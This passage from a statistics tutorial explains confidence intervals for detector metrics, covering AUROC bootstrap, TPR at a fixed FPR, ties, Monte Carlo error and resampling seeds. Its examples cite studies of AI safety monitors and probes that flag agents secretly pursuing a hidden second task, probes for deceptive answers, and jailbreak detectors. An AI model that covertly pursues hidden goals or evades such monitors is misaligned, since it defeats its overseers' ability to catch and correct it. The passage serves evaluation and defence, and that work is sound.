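where $\text{Beta}_q$ is the $q$ quantile of a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The lower end is 0 when $x=0$ and the upper end is 1 when $x=n$. For 81 of 200 the interval is 33.6% to 47.7%. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is a little wider than it has to be.

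With 200 positives and a TPR near 40%, all of these methods agree to within half a point. They disagree when a good detector meets a small test set, as when it flags 19 of 20 positives:

| Method | 95% interval for 19 of 20 |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.854 to 1.046 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.850 to 1 |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0.773 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.764 to 0.991 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.751 to 0.999 |

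The percentile bootstrap's lower end is almost ten points above Clopper–Pearson's because the data contain only one miss, so few resamples contain more than three misses. If the detector had flagged all 20 positives, the bootstrap interval would have no width, as with a perfect AUROC. A detector with a true TPR of 95% flags all 20 positives in 36% of test sets ($0.95^{20}$), and each of those intervals excludes the true TPR. The bootstrap interval's coverage in this case therefore cannot exceed 64%.

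Anglin's simulations used sample sizes from 10 to 250, true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95, and 2,000 resamples per interval. The simple formula and the percentile bootstrap did worst. At a true proportion of 0.95, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage. BCa raised coverage but still had problems when the sample was small and the proportion high. Coverage stayed much closer to 95% with Wilson and Agresti–Coull, and never fell below 95% with Clopper–Pearson.

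To correct the bootstrap, Anglin adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling, a method she calls pseudo-count regularization. For 19 hits in 20, the evaluator draws 22 examples at a time from 20 hits and 2 misses. With this correction, coverage was at least 95% at every sample size and proportion she presents, and the intervals were no wider than BCa's. The method is most useful for metrics that are not simple proportions, such as F1, which combines precision and recall. For a TPR at a fixed threshold, the Wilson formula serves the same purpose without resampling.

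The same work helps in planning a test set. To estimate a true TPR of 90% to within 5 points using the Agresti–Coull interval, an evaluator needs 145 positives. Estimating it to within 2.5 points requires 562. For a true TPR of 70%, the numbers are 320 and 1,288.

Such an interval describes the TPR at one threshold, whatever the true FPR of that threshold is. The evaluator should therefore also measure the FPR on the test negatives and give it an interval. If a threshold calibrated to 1% FPR flags 14 of 1,000 test negatives, the Wilson interval for the FPR is 0.84% to 2.3%, which is compatible with 1%. A claim about "TPR at 1% FPR" is stronger than one about "TPR at a threshold of 0.73", so its interval has to include the error in the threshold, even if the threshold was set on a separate calibration set.

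### A threshold taken from the test negatives

Most papers that report TPR at 1% FPR find the threshold from the test negatives. With 1,000 negatives, they take the tenth-highest negative score, so that exactly ten negatives score at or above it if there are no ties. To build the interval, the evaluator has to repeat that choice in every resample:

1. Multiply the target FPR by the number of negatives and round down. Call the result $k$. Here it is 10.
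2. Draw the positives and the negatives with replacement, each class separately.
3. Find the $k$th-highest score among the resampled negatives. This is the threshold for this resample only.
4. Store the share of resampled positives at or above that threshold.

The percentiles of the stored values give the interval, as they did for AUROC. A common mistake is to compute the threshold once from the full test set and reuse it for every resample. The output looks normal, but the interval leaves out the sampling error in the threshold.

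That error has a simple exact distribution. For each test negative, let $u$ be the share of all negatives in the population that score at least as high. If scores never tie, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the detector's scores look like. The true FPR of a threshold at the $k$th-highest of $N$ negatives is the $k$th-smallest of these $N$ values. It is at most $q$ whenever at least $k$ of them are at most $q$, so

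$$P(\text{true FPR}\le q)=\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}q^j(1-q)^{N-j}.$$

This is the cumulative distribution function of $\text{Beta}(k,\,N+1-k)$. Its mean is $k/(N+1)$, which is very close to the target, but the true FPR varies considerably from one threshold to another. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 negatives, the 95% range for the true FPR is 0.48% to 1.7%. Two teams that each publish a "TPR at 1% FPR" from 1,000 negatives could easily have true FPRs that differ by a factor of two.

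The bootstrap reproduces this variation quite well at $k=10$. The tenth-highest score in a resample usually lies between the fifth-highest and about the seventeenth-highest scores of the original negatives, and those ranks correspond to the same range of FPRs.

The beta distribution also gives the chance that a threshold's true FPR exceeds the 1% limit. With the tenth-highest score as the threshold, this happens in about 46% of test sets. Someone who has promised an operator at most one false alarm per hundred harmless inputs may prefer the fifth-highest score, which reduces the chance to about 3%. This also lowers the TPR, because the threshold is now set for an FPR of 0.5%.

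Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use the same kind of threshold to test whether a language model has memorized a given text. They compare the probability the model assigns to that text with the probabilities it assigns to control texts, which serve as negatives because the model cannot have seen them in training. To hold the FPR at $\alpha$ with $N$ controls, they take the $K$th-highest control score, where $K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$, and flag only scores strictly above it. For a target of 1% with 1,000 controls, $K$ is again 10.

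Their guarantee is that the false positive rate, averaged over all the control sets one might have drawn, is at most $K/(N+1)$. They stress that this bound may not hold for the particular set in hand. The beta distribution describes how far the false positive rate at one set's threshold can stray from the average. Their formula also gives the smallest false positive rate that a given number of controls can support. For a target of 0.1%, the test needs at least 999 controls, because with 998 $K$ rounds down to zero and the test can never flag anything.

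Shuai (2026), in *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection*, measured threshold error directly. Shuai trained classifiers to pick out handshakes and falls in 520 short recordings of 47 people, with different people for training, validation and testing. To isolate the effect of the threshold, Shuai kept each trained classifier fixed, resampled the validation people 1,000 times, and each time reset the threshold to keep the FPR on the validation recordings at or below 10%. For one classifier, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the FPR on the test recordings were 6.2% and 12.4%. For another, they were 9.3% and 15.7%, and most of its thresholds gave a test FPR above 10%.

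### How much the threshold adds to the interval

An approximate formula shows how errors in the threshold become errors in the TPR. The estimated TPR differs from the true TPR at exactly 1% FPR for two reasons. The test positives are a sample, which contributes the usual variance of a proportion. The threshold's true FPR also misses 1% by some amount, with a variance of about $\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/n_-$ according to the beta distribution. If the ROC curve has slope $r$ at that point, a miss of one unit in FPR changes the TPR by about $r$ units. The positives and negatives are independent samples, so the variances add:

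$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\text{TPR}})\approx\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_+}+r^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_-}.$$

The slope $r$ is the density of positive scores at the threshold divided by the density of negative scores there. At a low FPR it tends to be large, because negatives are much scarcer than positives at such high scores.

For example, suppose both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.93 then means that their means are 2.09 standard deviations apart. An FPR of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negative mean, which is 0.24 standard deviations above the positive mean. The TPR is therefore 40.5%, and the slope is $e^{(2.33^2-0.24^2)/2}$, or about 14.5.

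With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, the first term in the variance is 0.00121 and the second is 0.00209. The 95% interval extends 11.3 points on either side of the estimate, from about 29% to 52%. Without the second term, it would extend only 6.8 points. Someone who forgets to recompute the threshold would report this narrower interval, which would contain the true TPR at 1% FPR only about 76% of the time.

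The threshold matters less at higher FPRs, where the ROC curve is flatter:

| Target FPR | TPR | Slope of the ROC curve | Half-width, threshold held fixed | Half-width, threshold recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.0% | 1.6 | 5.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 67.1% | 3.5 | 6.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 1% | 40.5% | 14.5 | 6.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 0.1% | 15.8% | 71.6 | 5.1 points | 14.9 points |

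The last row is only a warning, because an interval of 15.8% plus or minus 14.9 points gives almost no information about the detector. The normal approximation behind it is also poor when a single negative sets the threshold.

Adding negatives narrows the interval for the TPR at 1% FPR much more than it does for AUROC, whose standard error barely changed when the number of negatives quadrupled. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 negatives cuts the half-width from 11.3 to 8.1 points, while going from 200 to 800 positives cuts it only to 9.6. Extra negatives are therefore useful in benchmarks for rare behaviours, which have few positives. With 200 positives, however, the half-width can't fall below 6.8 points, no matter how many negatives are added.

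An evaluator with real scores can estimate the slope by dividing the difference in TPR between two nearby FPRs by the difference in FPR. In the normal example, the TPR is 31.3% at 0.5% FPR and 46.7% at 1.5%, which gives a slope of 15.4. The estimate is rough when few negatives lie between the two points. It can still help check the code, because a bootstrap interval that matches the first term alone almost certainly comes from code that keeps the threshold fixed.

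### Ties and interpolation

The beta distribution assumes that scores never tie. This is reasonable for a probe with a continuous output, but not for a language model that scores each input with a whole number from 0 to 100.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing software and office tasks and compared how well probes and monitors worked as detectors. Some of the agents secretly pursued a second task, and the detectors had to flag the steps that came after an agent had started on it. The monitors were other language models that read the transcript and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. For each detector, they used the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 1%, 2% or 5% of the negative steps.

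On one agent, a monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol gave the top score of 100 to about 1.1% of the negative steps. No threshold could separate these tied steps, so staying within a 1% FPR meant flagging nothing, and the monitor's TPR at that limit was zero. The 2% limit left room to flag all the tied steps, which raised the TPR to 60.3% at an actual FPR of 1.1%. A probe on the same agent had TPRs of 73.0%, 83.3% and 93.6% at the three limits.

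Many programs would have reported a TPR of about 55% at 1% FPR for the monitor, instead of zero, because they draw straight lines between the points of the ROC curve. Here the line runs from an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 0 to an FPR of 1.1% and a TPR of 60.3%. An operator could reach the 55% point only by flagging a random 10 out of every 11 steps that score 100. Shuai also warns that when scores tie, there may be no threshold that achieves an interpolated TPR.

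Neither 0% nor 55% describes the monitor well. When scores are coarse, reporting the TPR and actual FPR at the thresholds that exist is more informative. Here, the TPR is 60.3% at an FPR of 1.1%. If the evaluator chooses that threshold in advance, both rates are ordinary proportions, and the Wilson formula applies to each provided the examples are independent.

Resampling also creates ties, even among continuous scores, because it draws some negatives more than once. In about 37% of resamples, the tenth- and eleventh-highest negatives are copies of the same example. The $k$th-highest score is still a well-defined threshold in these cases. Code that flags at most $k$ negatives will behave slightly differently, so the same function should process the full test set and all the resamples.

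### When few negatives reach the threshold

Suppose the target FPR is 0.1% and there are 1,000 negatives. Then $k$ is 1, and the threshold is the score of the highest-scoring negative. A resample contains that negative with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and its threshold is then the same as in the original data. In another 23% of resamples, the threshold is the second-highest score in the original data. The bootstrap distribution of the threshold is therefore concentrated on a few values, with most of the weight on one of them.

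What's worse, no resample can have a threshold above the highest-scoring negative in the test set, and the correct threshold for 0.1% FPR is often higher than that. With 1,000 test negatives, the probability that all of them score below the correct threshold is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. When that happens, every bootstrap threshold is too low, so the resampled TPRs are too high, apart from noise from resampling the positives. Drawing more resamples doesn't help. At 1% FPR the probability is only about 0.004%, so the problem can be ignored.

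The beta distribution still works in the extreme tail because it is exact for any $k$. It gives a direct answer to the question of how many negatives a target FPR needs:

| Negatives at or above the threshold | 95% range of the true FPR, as a multiple of the target | Negatives needed for 1% FPR | Negatives needed for 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 3.7 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.7 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
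| 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Ahmed and Imtiaz state the minimum requirement: the smallest FPR a test can resolve is roughly one divided by the number of negatives. Their fingerprint test had 14,400 pairs from different fingers, so an FPR of one in 10,000 corresponds to between one and two pairs. Their face test had two million, which leaves 200 above the same threshold. The first row of the table shows how little the minimum buys. A sensible working rule is to have at least ten negatives at or above the threshold before publishing a bootstrap interval, and to choose a less strict FPR if the data cannot supply them. (Fitting a curve to the highest scores is another option, but the result then depends on the shape of the curve in a region with almost no data.)

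Some evaluations report no false positives at all. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas still give an upper limit for the FPR in that case, whereas the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0. The Clopper–Pearson limit follows from the same argument as the lower bound for a perfect AUROC. For $N$ independent negatives, it is

$$1-0.025^{1/N}\approx\frac{3.7}{N}.$$

For 1,000 negatives, that is 0.37%. The "rule of three" gives $3/N$ because it uses a one-sided 95% limit. The limit is the same even if the evaluator set the threshold just above the highest-scoring test negative to get zero false positives.

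The same formula can be solved for the number of negatives needed to support a claim about the FPR. If there are no false alarms, a claim that the FPR is below 1% requires 368 negatives, and a claim that it is below 0.1% requires 3,688. With one false alarm, the 0.1% claim requires about 5,600.

### Bands around the whole ROC curve

Papers often draw a shaded band around the ROC curve, usually by computing a 95% interval for the TPR at each FPR and joining the ends. This pointwise band has 95% coverage at any single FPR the reader picks beforehand, but the chance that it contains the entire true curve is lower. That lower chance applies when a reader scans the plot for the FPR where two detectors differ most.

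An evaluator who reports the TPR at only a few FPRs, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, can use a 98.3% interval for each. The chance that any of the three intervals misses the true TPR is then at most 5%, assuming each has its stated coverage.

A simultaneous band is designed to contain the whole curve at once. To build one with the bootstrap, the evaluator divides each resampled curve's deviation from the original curve by the standard error at each FPR and records the largest value along the curve. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the multiplier on the standard error, which widens the band everywhere. It makes sense to start the curve at an FPR with at least ten negatives above the threshold, because the standard errors at lower FPRs are unreliable.

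Bands with a mathematical guarantee also exist, but they are too wide to be useful at strict thresholds. With 1,000 negatives, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed FPR is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one at every threshold. At an observed FPR of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 5.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for ten false alarms in 1,000 is much narrower, at 0.48% to 1.8%, because it covers only one threshold.

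### Calibration errors that resampling cannot detect

All of these intervals assume that the code sets the stated threshold and that the negatives come from the population the claim is about. Both assumptions have failed in published work on detectors, with larger effects than the sampling error in the examples above.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to replicate a widely cited probe for deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had reported that the probe reached a TPR of at least 96% at 1% FPR. It scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply, and the reply's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of reply scores on harmless data, but the released code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by using this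 token-level threshold. When they corrected it, the TPR on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The TPR fell, so the corrected threshold must have been higher, which means the original one flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. Differences in reply length can cause this. For example, a set might contain 98 replies of 200 tokens with low scores and two replies of five tokens with high scores. The short replies supply only ten of the 19,610 tokens, so they have almost no influence on the pooled 99th percentile. A threshold set there can easily flag both short replies, or 2% of the total.

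A bootstrap would not have caught the mistake, because it would have run the same faulty code on every resample and produced an interval around 96%. One line of code can catch it by applying the threshold to the calibration replies and counting how many are flagged. If the share is well above 1%, something is wrong. Cooney and colleagues add that the original paper had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer of the model, caused large swings in TPR.

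The second assumption fails when the negatives that set the threshold differ from the inputs the detector will meet. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, then measured the FPR on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For the MTK detector, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models the detector was reading.

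The difference must come mostly from the prompts themselves, not from chance in the calibration sample. With the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 200 negatives, the beta distribution gives a 95% range of 2.4% to 8.4% for the true FPR on further Dolly prompts, and all four results are above that range. A bootstrap over the Dolly prompts would not reveal this difference.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents that compare texts for similarity, found an even larger change. Its calibrated rule raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. By the formula for zero false positives, that would put the true FPR below 1.9%. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, the same rule flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. The new replies came from different request templates and source formats. Because both changed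 together, the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

The thresholds in *Telling FIBS* have a related limitation, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set them on the same negative steps they used for evaluation. A probe's FPR of 1.0% therefore holds by construction. The TPRs allow a fair comparison of detectors on those tasks, but they do not show that the same threshold would still flag 1% of harmless steps on new tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to realistic deployment.

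Cooper and colleagues state that their test's guarantee holds only if the controls match the texts under examination in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. For a deployed detector, the equivalent is to set the threshold on a sample of real traffic and measure the FPR on a separate part of it. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with prompts from real users. The FPR moved closer to the target, but at the new threshold the detectors mostly missed some families of attack, including some with a high AUROC.

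## Choosing the number of resamples and the resampling seed

A bootstrap interval depends on the number of resamples, $B$, and the resampling seed. Neither is a property of the detector, so ideally neither should affect the published result. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, two runs of 1,000 resamples with different seeds might put the lower endpoint at 0.904 and 0.906, although both use the same scores. This difference is Monte Carlo error, and a short calculation gives its typical size.

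### The Monte Carlo error of an endpoint

The AUROCs of all possible resamples have an exact 2.5th percentile, $q$, which a run with $B$ resamples only estimates. Each resample's AUROC falls at or below $q$ with probability $p=0.025$, so the share that does so in a run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}$. With 1,000 resamples this is about half a percentage point, so a typical run has between 2% and 3% of its values at or below $q$.

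To turn this error in the share into an error in AUROC, divide it by the density of the resampled AUROCs at $q$, written $g(q)$. Where the values are dense, a small step along the AUROC axis passes many of them, so a given error in the share moves the endpoint only slightly. The result is

$$\text{Monte Carlo error}\approx\frac{1}{g(q)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}.$$

If the resampled values are roughly normal, the density 1.96 standard errors from the centre is 0.0584 divided by the standard error. The square root of $0.025\times0.975$ is 0.156, and 0.156/0.0584 is 2.67, so

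$$\text{Monte Carlo error}\approx\frac{2.67\times\text{standard error}}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

The running example has a standard error of 0.0127, so its endpoints have a Monte Carlo error of 0.0011 with 1,000 resamples and 0.0003 with 10,000. The last two columns of the table give the chance that two runs with different seeds produce the same rounded endpoint, averaged over where the unrounded endpoint might fall between two rounded values.

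| Resamples | Monte Carlo error | Same to two decimals | Same to three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0034 | 62% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.0024 | 73% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 88% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0.0008 | 91% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 96% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 99% | 88% |

With 1,000 resamples, only the first two decimals of an interval endpoint are meaningful. With 10,000, the third is usually right or off by one. No number of resamples guarantees that different seeds will give the same rounded endpoint, because one very close to 0.905 can round to either 0.90 or 0.91.

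The TPR at 1% FPR has a much larger standard error in this example, about 5.7 percentage points. The Monte Carlo error of its interval endpoints is 0.5 points with 1,000 resamples and 0.15 with 10,000, so decimals of a percentage point are not worth printing. The resampled TPRs move in steps of half a point because there are 200 positives. Two runs will often give the same endpoint, and otherwise differ by at least half a point.

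Larger steps between possible AUROC values can cause larger jumps in the estimated percentile from run to run. For the six scores used earlier, the exact 2.5th percentile of the AUROC is 0.556, but about 6% of runs with 999 resamples would give 0.333 instead. With 9,999 resamples, this practically never happens.

An evaluator can also estimate the Monte Carlo error from the sorted values, without assuming a normal shape. Out of 9,999 stored values, the number at or below $q$ is 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.6, so there is a 95% chance that $q$ lies between the 219th and the 281st value. If those two values round to the same number, more resamples won't change the printed endpoint. For AUROC, this range is usually wider at the lower endpoint than at the upper one, because the long tail is on the low side.

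### Why people use 999 or 9,999

The $B$ sorted values divide the AUROC axis into $B+1$ gaps, and if there are no ties, another resample's AUROC is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that it falls below the $k$th value is therefore $k/(B+1)$. With 999 resamples, the 25th value corresponds to exactly 2.5%, and with 9,999 the 250th does. With 1,000 resamples, the program needs the "25.025th" value, so it must interpolate or round, and packages differ in how they do this.

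The choice hardly matters in practice. In the running example with 1,000 resamples, neighbouring values near the endpoint are about 0.0002 apart, a fifth of the Monte Carlo error. Using 1,000 or 10,000 resamples in a paper is fine.

More extreme percentiles require more resamples, because few resamples land that far out. For a 99% interval, the constant rises from 2.67 to 4.88, so the same Monte Carlo error takes 3.3 times as many resamples as for a 95% interval. An evaluator who reports the TPR at three FPRs with a 98.3% interval for each needs 2.2 times as many. For a 99.9% interval, 999 resamples are too few, because the lower endpoint would be the 0.5th smallest value, which doesn't exist.

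BCa intervals need more resamples too. The method estimates its bias correction from the same resamples, and error in that estimate changes which percentiles it uses as endpoints. When the bias and acceleration are both close to zero, the constant in the Monte Carlo error is about 3.4 instead of 2.67, so BCa needs roughly 60% more resamples for the same error.

### Published advice and current practice

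In their 1993 textbook, Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, and Robert Tibshirani advised that 1,000 resamples are enough for a confidence interval. Advice from that period was based on Monte Carlo error and sampling variation combined. By that standard 1,000 is plenty, because a new test set would move the endpoint by about one standard error, and the Monte Carlo error from 1,000 resamples adds only 0.4% to that variation. Even 200 resamples would add less than 2%.

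The case for larger numbers starts from the test set the evaluator already has. Two people who analyse the same scores in the same way should get the same answer, and computing time is cheap compared with labelled data. One strict criterion asks for a 95% chance that the share of the exact bootstrap distribution below the lower endpoint is within a tenth of its target, between 2.25% and 2.75%. That requires

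$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times0.975}{B}}\le0.0025,$$

or about 15,000 resamples. Statisticians who accept this argument often suggest 10,000 for routine work, and SciPy, the Python library for scientific computing, uses 9,999 by default.

The two positions are closer than they appear from the numbers. A small $B$ has little effect on coverage, because the interval is too short in some runs and too long in others, and these errors roughly cancel over many studies. However, it makes each published endpoint depend partly on the seed.

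Fingerprint researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured this effect. Wu (2007), in *Studies of Operational Measurement of ROC Curve on Large Fingerprint Data Sets*, separated the variation due to a finite test set from the variation due to a finite number of resamples. Wu, Martin and Kacker (2010), in *Further Studies of Bootstrap Variability for ROC Analysis on Large Datasets*, extended the work to five metrics, including AUROC. They had about 60,000 scores from same-finger pairs of prints and 120,000 from different-finger pairs. For each of two matching algorithms, they kept the scores fixed and repeated the entire bootstrap hundreds of times.

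For the more accurate algorithm, the TPR at 0.1% FPR had a standard error of 0.000331. Over 500 repetitions with 2,000 resamples each, the standard deviation was 0.0000198 for the lower endpoint and 0.0000192 for the upper one. The formula above predicts 0.0000198. This is a good test of the formula because the scores were real and the metric's threshold also varies between resamples.

Wu and colleagues recommended 2,000 resamples, using a tolerance of 0.02 for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a result divided by its mean. With 2,000 resamples, the coefficient was 0.016 for the standard error and 0.00002 for the interval endpoints. The endpoints' coefficient looks tiny because the endpoints were close to 1. Comparing their variation with the standard error is more useful, and they varied by about 6% of the standard error.

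That 6% was harmless in the fingerprint study, where it affected only the fifth decimal. In the running example, the same 2,000 resamples leave an error of 0.0008, which affects the third. A recommended $B$ from a study with 180,000 scores does not carry over to one with 1,200 if the goal is a fixed number of decimals. To get the Monte Carlo error down to a chosen value $\varepsilon$, an evaluator needs about

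$$B=\left(\frac{2.67\times\text{standard error}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

resamples. For an error of 0.0005 in the running example, this is 4,600.

The number of resamples varies widely across recent papers. Ahmed and Imtiaz used 200 in their biometric comparison. Luo and Peng (2026) used 5,000 in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, a study of whether AI agents answer benchmark questions correctly because they came across the answer during the test.

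Two hundred resamples is a low number, but it doesn't undermine the face result in the biometric comparison. With 59,489 same-person pairs, resampling pairs as if they were independent gives a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points. Monte Carlo error would be about a fifth of that, while the two systems differ by 0.8 points. Dependence between pairs is a far more serious problem for this result.

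For a detector with a few hundred test examples, 9,999 resamples is a sensible default. If a conclusion depends on the third decimal, 100,000 is still feasible.

### More resamples do not replace more examples

As $B$ grows, the interval in the running example settles at about 0.905 to 0.955. The extra resamples draw on the same 200 positives, so the interval does not shrink towards 0.93, and only more test examples would narrow it.

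The standard deviation of the resampled AUROCs is already the estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{B}$, as if the resamples were new measurements, wrongly makes the interval shrink as $B$ grows. With $B = 10{,}000$, the standard error becomes 0.000127 instead of 0.0127. The resulting interval, 0.9298 to 0.9302, describes only how precisely the resamples estimate the mean of the bootstrap distribution.

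### What a resampling seed fixes

A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a particular generator produces. Two people who use the same seed and generator can still get different resamples if their programs use those numbers differently.

A seed alone is not enough to identify the resampling draws, because they also depend on the type of generator. NumPy, the Python library that most detector code uses for random draws, has an older generator called RandomState and a newer one called Generator. They use different algorithms by default, so a seed of 40 produces different draws in each. SciPy accepts an integer seed or either kind of generator for its bootstrap intervals.

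The library version can also matter. NumPy's developers keep the older generator's output the same across versions but allow the newer one's to change. R 3.6.0, released in 2019, changed the default method for drawing random samples, so a script with the same seed can draw different examples after the upgrade.

The same seed can produce different resamples if the order of the data changes, because the generator picks positions in a list, not examples. Suppose it picks positions 1, 3 and 3 from the positives in the six-score example. If the file lists them as 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, the resample contains 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If another program has sorted them from low to high, the same draw gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Reordering doesn't change the test set's AUROC. Sorting the examples by a permanent identifier before drawing keeps the resamples the same.

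Like a new seed, these differences all move the endpoints by about the Monte Carlo error and introduce no bias, so their effect is small when $B$ is large.

Parallel computing can cause a more serious error. Suppose eight processes each compute 1,250 resamples, and each starts from seed 0. They all produce the same 1,250 resamples, so the 10,000 stored values are eight copies of one run. The Monte Carlo error is nearly three times the error expected for the reported $B$. Each process needs its own stream of random numbers, and a generator can produce all the streams from a single starting seed.

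mozanalysis, Mozilla's package for analysing experiments, avoids duplicates by using a different seed for every draw of its Bayesian bootstrap, a variant that gives the examples random weights instead of redrawing them. The seeds are consecutive integers, and the documentation warns users not to use them elsewhere in the same calculation. The warning matters when someone repeats a run to see whether the result is stable. With 10,000 draws, a run that starts at seed 0 and another that starts at seed 1 have 9,999 seeds in common. Their endpoints would agree almost perfectly and say nothing about Monte Carlo error.

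Programs also differ in how they handle resamples they can't use, such as pooled ones with only one class. One program may draw a replacement, while another skips the resample and ends up with fewer than $B$ values. Discarding resamples can also bias the result. evalutils, a Python package for evaluating medical-imaging algorithms, has a function for detectors with only a few possible scores that discards any resample missing one of those scores. A score that occurs once in the test set is missing from about 37% of resamples, all of which the function discards. Anyone who discards resamples should report how many and why.

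The resampling seed does not affect the scores, which depend on the trained detector (and therefore on its training seed) and on the hardware that runs it.

### A short implementation

This Python function computes the stratified percentile interval for AUROC. It takes two NumPy arrays, the positives' scores and the negatives' scores, each in a fixed order.

```python
import numpy as np

def auroc(pos, neg):
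    neg = np.sort(neg)
    lower = np.searchsorted(neg, pos, side="left")
    lower_or_tied = np.searchsorted(neg, pos, side="right")
    return (lower + lower_or_tied).sum() / (2 * len(pos) * len(neg))

def auroc_interval(pos, neg, B=9999, seed=1):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)      # set once, before the loop
    values = np.empty(B)
    for b in range(B):
        i = rng.integers(0, len(pos), size=len(pos))
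        j = rng.integers(0, len(neg), size=len(neg))
        values[b] = auroc(pos[i], neg[j])
    values.sort()
    k = (B + 1) // 40                      # 250 when B is 9,999
    return auroc(pos, neg), values[k - 1], values[B - k]
```

For each positive, the `auroc` function counts the negatives with a lower score and those with a lower or equal score. Averaging the two counts makes each tie count as one half. The last line subtracts one from each rank because Python numbers positions from zero. For the six scores, the function should return 0.889, 0.556 and 1 with practically any seed, so these scores are a convenient test of the code.

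### Choosing a seed by its result

Someone who wants a better-looking interval can run the bootstrap with many seeds and publish the best result. Suppose a customer will accept the detector only if the lower endpoint is at least 0.910, and the endpoint with unlimited resamples would be 0.905. With 200 resamples, a single seed has about a 2% chance of reaching 0.910, and the chance that at least one of twenty seeds reaches it is roughly one in three. With 10,000 resamples, the endpoint would have to be about fifteen Monte Carlo errors too high to reach 0.910, which no realistic number of seeds would produce.

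A large $B$ is therefore the best protection. Choosing the seed before looking at any results also helps, although readers usually can't verify this, even when the seed is a popular one such as 0 or 42.

Anyone who has the scores can test for seed shopping by rerunning the bootstrap with ten unrelated seeds and comparing the new endpoints with the published one. The standard deviation of the new endpoints estimates the Monte Carlo error, and the published endpoint should fall within their spread. An endpoint well outside it suggests a chosen seed, a different method or a bug, but the test cannot distinguish between these. With a small $B$, a single endpoint two Monte Carlo errors from the average is weak evidence, because a seed picked without looking at the results gives an endpoint at least that far away about 5% of the time.

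A seed that selects the test data leaves much more room for picking a favorable result than a bootstrap seed does. Luo and Peng used 13 as the seed both to draw their 150 questions from a larger benchmark and to run the bootstrap. Changing the bootstrap seed would move an endpoint of the confidence interval by about 4% of a standard error, whereas changing the selection seed would produce a different test set and could easily move the estimate itself by a full standard error. Nothing suggests that they picked either seed for its result, and they froze the questions as part of the design. But a paper that reports a seed should state which random step it controlled.

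### A fixed seed that repeats a mistake

The evalutils function that computes an AUROC interval uses a fixed seed of 40 and 100 resamples by default. For a test set of $n$ examples, numbered from 0 to $n-1$, it draws positions using NumPy's `randint` with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of $n-1$. Because `randint` excludes the upper limit, the function never draws the last example.

According to NumPy's documentation, however, `randint` includes its lower limit but excludes its upper one. The highest position it can draw is therefore $n-2$, so the last example in the file never appears in a resample. The upper limit should be $n$. An upper limit of $n-1$ would have been correct with `random_integers`, an older function that includes its upper limit. A related package, grand_challenge_metrics, contains the same line and seed.

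The mistake usually has too small an effect to notice. In the running example, leaving out one positive that scored below every negative would raise the centre of the resampled AUROCs by 0.005, and leaving out a typical example would change it by far less. The effect is larger when there are few positives. For example, if a file ends with its 10 positives, the AUROC is 0.93, and the last positive scores above only half of the negatives, then the other nine have an AUROC of 0.978. The resampled values centre on 0.978 instead of 0.93.

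The six scores give the most extreme case. If the file lists the three negatives first and then the positives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the function never draws the 0.4. That is the only positive that scores below any negative, so every resample the function keeps has an AUROC of 1. The interval therefore runs from 1 to 1 and excludes the test set's AUROC of 0.889.

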